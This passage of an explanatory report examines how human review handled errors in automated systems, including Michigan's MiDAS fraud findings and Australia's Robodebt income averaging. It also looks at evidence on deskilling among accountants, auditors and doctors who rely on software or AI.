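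Accounts of MiDAS often give its error rate as 93%. That number comes from an early review of part of the cases, in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The final figure was lower, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

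| How the agency reached its finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These totals cover only people who had not appealed. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the investigators, because their cases weren't chosen at random. The system may have referred cases with stronger evidence, which would have led to fewer reversals even if the investigators were careless. Or it may have referred the most doubtful cases, in which case the investigators reduced reversals by more than the measured difference.

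The figures also leave out the people whom investigators cleared, since the state reviewed only cases that ended in a penalty. This can make human review look less useful than it was. Suppose the computer flags 1,000 people for fraud and 850 are innocent. If the state penalizes them all without human review, it will later reverse 85% of the findings. If investigators first clear 730 of the innocent people and none of the guilty, the state will penalize 120 innocent people and 150 guilty ones, and will later reverse 44% of the findings. Investigators who removed 86% of the false accusations would appear to have only halved the error rate. Michigan's investigators may have done much worse, but we can't tell from the reversal rates alone.

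Involving staff was not enough, since more than two in five of the findings that involved an investigator still failed a later review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in this group when the review was about half finished. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so the person appeared to have earned money during weeks without work. The US Labor Department later disallowed this use of averaging. An investigator who followed the agency's method carefully would have made the same mistake.

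Another 15% of these reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and received new information. An investigator could have prevented these errors by contacting the claimant earlier.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A computer could detect the overpayment by comparing records, but those records weren't good evidence of what someone intended when they filled in a form. Claimants had to repay the money either way, but a finding of fraud added a penalty.

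Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) later accepted the change as part of a court settlement. The state overturned 43,928 findings and set out to refund $20.8 million. The agency's fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. This growth may have looked like evidence that the system was catching more fraud.

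### Robodebt and a rule that review could not fix

Australia made a similar error in its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, by averaging income over a whole year. The scheme, which is separate from the penalty system that Deloitte later reviewed, was used to find welfare recipients who had understated their earnings. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The government divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, as Information Age describes.

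Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a year by working full time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The student then returns to university and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have failed to report A$13,000 earned while receiving benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the government will demand A$6,500 that the student does not owe.

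The calculation works only for people who earn about the same all year. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed averaging for the royal commission that investigated Robodebt, wrote in The Conversation that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. These people also often need benefits for part of a year. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), an average of almost A$2,000 each.

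Someone reviewing the student's debt could have checked the tax record, divided by 26 and found the arithmetic correct. A more careful reviewer could have asked for payslips and canceled the debt, but the rule would have stayed in place and the system would have kept sending demands to other people. This is roughly what happened. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, from Community Legal Centres Australia, notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. If 5% of 500,000 people had appealed and all had won, 475,000 debts would have remained.

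The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Checking individual cases more carefully could not have fixed the legal problem, because an average alone did not give the government lawful grounds for raising a debt. If a person had steady earnings, the demand might have been accurate, and a reviewer comparing it with payslips would have found nothing to correct.

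Officials had reason to doubt the rule before the scheme began. In early 2015, the social services department warned that the plan would need new legislation, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that later went to the cabinet didn't disclose the use of income averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summarized the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Requiring a person to find real evidence for each debt would certainly have prevented many false ones, but people designed Robodebt, approved it and kept it running after others had objected. The commission also recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, which is better suited to this kind of failure. A welfare lawyer who read "annual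 income ÷ 26" could have identified the fault without looking at any individual case. The lawyer would still have needed someone with the power to stop the scheme, which ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

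## Whether people keep the skill to check the machine

A lawyer would have needed to know how welfare recipients earn their money to find the fault in Robodebt's formula. Auditors who review AI's work also need this kind of knowledge, and most of today's reviewers gained it by doing the routine work that AI now does first.

Holmstrom and Peters note that auditors develop judgment on the job, starting with tasks that are easy to automate. A junior who matches 2,000 of the wholesaler's invoices with delivery notes learns what an ordinary delivery note looks like, and may notice years later when one looks wrong. Marc Welters told Alkan that AI is arriving first in the work that used to train juniors, such as reconciliations and document review. Clients may have a similar problem. Birchall (2026) warns in *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles* that AI is replacing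 the entry-level work that trained generations of finance chiefs.

Experienced auditors may lose a skill that new auditors may never acquire. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill through long reliance on AI. A firm can detect that loss by testing people and comparing the results with their earlier work, but new recruits have no earlier work to compare.

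### An accounting firm that forgot a step

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. For seven years from 2008, its accountants used specialized non-AI software to manage records of clients' buildings, machinery and other long-lasting assets.

This work is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax returns may spread the cost of an asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, but the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, the client has deducted €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 in its tax returns, so somebody has to record and track the €23,750 difference. If nobody does this for several years, the difference becomes hard to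 trace.

AccComp's accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software produced a report that looked like the official tax form. The reports were so reliable that the tax authorities, who used to contact the accountants routinely, had few questions.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. Because the software worked, the accountants paid less attention to it. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations, and they submitted its reports without examining them. One recalled tuning out during training, and another answered the tax agency's questions by pasting in the software's suggested replies. Without practice, the accountants forgot parts of the work. Two had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. The less they knew, the harder it would have been to work by hand, so they had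 even more reason to rely on the software.

Managers became complacent too. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. Because the software saved time and caused no visible problems, they never required the other accountants to attend outside courses or tested what they knew.

The loss became apparent only after AccComp replaced the software in 2015 to simplify its IT. The designated expert disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency started asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the old software had always done it. One accountant said the staff "didn't even know" this step was necessary. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the errors.

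The accountants then studied tax law, worked out how the software had calculated old clients' figures and practiced on example cases. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, so the loss was at least partly reversible, but recovery took more than a year.

The study is based on interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had measured their skills beforehand. The expert's departure and the new system's missing features also made the disruption worse. AccComp's accountants kept records rather than auditing them, and their software was almost never wrong. Today's AI agents still produce faulty working papers, and auditors who notice the faults might stay more alert.

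### What other professions have measured

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured skill loss among auditors who use AI. *AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, cites an experiment by Seow (2011) in which novices found more weaknesses in a company's controls when they explored on their own than when they relied on a computer system. That suggests a tool can narrow what people look for while they use it, but not that they lose skill afterwards.

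Doctors' skills are easier to measure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for growths called polyps, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

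| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence that it made either group better or worse afterwards.

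An earlier Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), reported that experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to reading this drop as a loss of skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would be expected to lower it.

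The Norwegian trial is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The evidence on beginners is weaker, since three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether the beginners would have learned more without it.

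The reassuring result may not apply to auditing. The Norwegian doctors still performed the whole examination themselves, with AI pointing things out, whereas an auditor who receives a finished working paper gets no practice in preparing one. The doctors also used AI for only 69 to 312 colonoscopies each, while AccComp's accountants relied on their software for seven years. Auditors who use AI agents every day will be more like the accountants in both respects.

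Evidence on learning a new skill is less reassuring. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomized trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, and diagnosing errors is much of a reviewer's job.

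According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the high scorers asked the assistant about concepts or requested explanations, while the low scorers had it do the whole task or fix their errors. The trial was small, and the quiz came right after the task, so it can't show what the engineers would have remembered months later.

### What people in audit firms say

Seethamraju and Hecimovic, of the University of Sydney, interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or audit managers and two technology specialists. Most worked at Big Four firms. Their paper appeared in 2025, before the largest rollouts of AI agents.

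The interviewees had not yet seen staff lose competence, and they thought firms could prevent it by training staff, limiting AI to narrow tasks and leaving its use optional. But audit managers who chose not to use a mature tool had to explain why, which must discourage some from refusing. One interviewee said the firm would not adopt tools that work like "huge black boxes", because clients would object and auditors couldn't document the work properly.

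Several others worried that juniors would lose interest in routine work and become complacent. One partner warned that auditors would lose experience if firms gave AI tasks that require a lot of judgment.

Partners at firms that are investing heavily in AI have an incentive to be optimistic about its effects. More importantly, AccComp's managers would probably have given the same reassuring answers in 2014. Its team leader later recalled that while the software was in use, nobody had realized that staff might lose their skills.

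The larger surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In a 2026 survey by the research firm IDC for Caseware, which sells audit software, 66% of respondents were embedding or piloting AI, and 64% wanted validation to be mandatory. Caseware benefits if firms believe their rivals are adopting AI, and neither figure measures how carefully anyone checks the AI. Alkan reports a 2026 Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, in which only one in five had tested a plan for responding to AI failures. Grant Thornton sells advisory services, so this finding may also help it win business. Still, such a test would have helped AccComp, because a week without its software might have revealed the problem years earlier.

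### Why people who say they check may not

People throughout AccComp told the researchers that staff should keep checking automated work, but the accountants who used the software recalled mostly trusting it. One described checking its output "at an approximate level only".

People who say they check the machine's work may be sincere but wrong. They often describe what they think they should do. An auditor can also glance at the totals in a working paper and believe that this was a review. Even someone who reads every line could fail to notice a missing step if they have lost the relevant knowledge.

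Compliance staff may also be poor judges of how well they use AI. Analysts at OCBC, the Singapore bank, found AI-written explanations of alerts helpful, but such explanations were sometimes misleading, and a survey of the analysts would not have revealed that.

Firms can observe some of the checking reviewers do directly. An audit platform could record whether a reviewer opened the bank statement behind a figure. A reviewer who approves 40 working papers in an eight-hour day can't have averaged more than 12 minutes on each, even if they report more in a survey. These records don't show whether the reviewer understood the evidence, so firms would still need to test reviewers with planted errors.

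### Which old skills new auditors need

New auditors may not need everything their predecessors learned. One partner in the Sydney interviews thought the skills for repetitive tasks could become obsolete without harm, because juniors were learning so many technical skills instead. Mukkamala (2026), in *Stop Training CPAs for Yesterday's Work*, also wants training to change as AI changes how accountants spend their time. KPMG's Sebastian Stöckle told Alkan that auditors need to know more about data and technology and, above all, be able to challenge what AI produces.

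Stalick (2026) argues in *How early-career accountants and their employers can thrive in the AI era* that AI doesn't reduce the need for people who understand the numbers, and in many ways raises the standard they must meet.

AccComp's experience suggests that understanding the work matters more than being able to do it by hand. The accountants could have done the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but they didn't know a step was necessary, so they couldn't set it up or notice that it was missing. Similarly, an auditor may never need to copy figures from 60 invoices by hand, but does need to know that a client's own delivery note is weaker evidence than a letter from the customer.

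It is unclear whether people can learn these skills well without doing the tedious work first. In *Where Do Your First-Years Get Their Reps Now?*, Staut (2026) sensibly advises firms to ask what else a task provides before they remove it.

Better AI would further reduce the need for old skills. AccComp could have avoided the disruption by keeping its software, and an audit firm could arrange a second supplier in case the first fails. But the firm would still need people who understand the work if both tools made the same mistake or the rules changed before either supplier noticed.

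### Remedies and how to test them

"There is no established solution against deskilling right now," said Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, in the June 2026 article that Scientific American republished. Several proposals are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them on auditors.

*AI as Teammate* describes regular practice without AI as the most straightforward remedy in principle. AccComp's recovery supports this, as does Carrasco's finding that junior auditors caught more planted errors if they had prepared similar work first. But neither tested occasional practice alongside years of AI use. The time required might be tolerable. A junior who handles 400 working papers a year and prepares one in 20 by hand, at six hours each, would spend 120 hours, or three working weeks, on this practice. Firms would probably be tempted to skip it during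 the busy season.

Simulated cases could let auditors practice away from client deadlines. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* recommends replacing learning "by osmosis" with deliberate, simulation-based training, though the institute's parent company sells software to accountants. A simulation can include a problem that a junior might not encounter in years of real audits, such as a forged delivery note, and the trainer knows the right answer. Firms could adapt the invented companies that Huang and colleagues built to test AI agents. They would still need evidence that people who do well in simulations find more errors in real files.

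Better explanations may help novices. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Arnold and colleagues (2023), who found that systems can limit deskilling by automatically showing explanations suited to the user's level of knowledge. AccComp's accountants had to open the explanations in their software themselves, and rarely did. Holmstrom and Peters propose to test a different remedy, in which auditors rank what motivates them in their work before they make a judgment, but the proposal contains no results.

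Rotation could prevent the kind of loss AccComp had when knowledge left with one person. The firm now expects the whole team to know the rules, with the team leader as a last resort. An audit firm could also move juniors between manual and AI-assisted work, but it isn't known how often they would need to switch to keep their skills.

A large firm could test whether manual work helps people keep the skill to check AI by randomly assigning half of its new recruits to three weeks of it a year, while the others only review AI's work. After two years, it could give both groups the same faulty AI-written papers to review and a similar task to complete without AI. If the groups did equally well, the firm could drop the manual work with much less worry.
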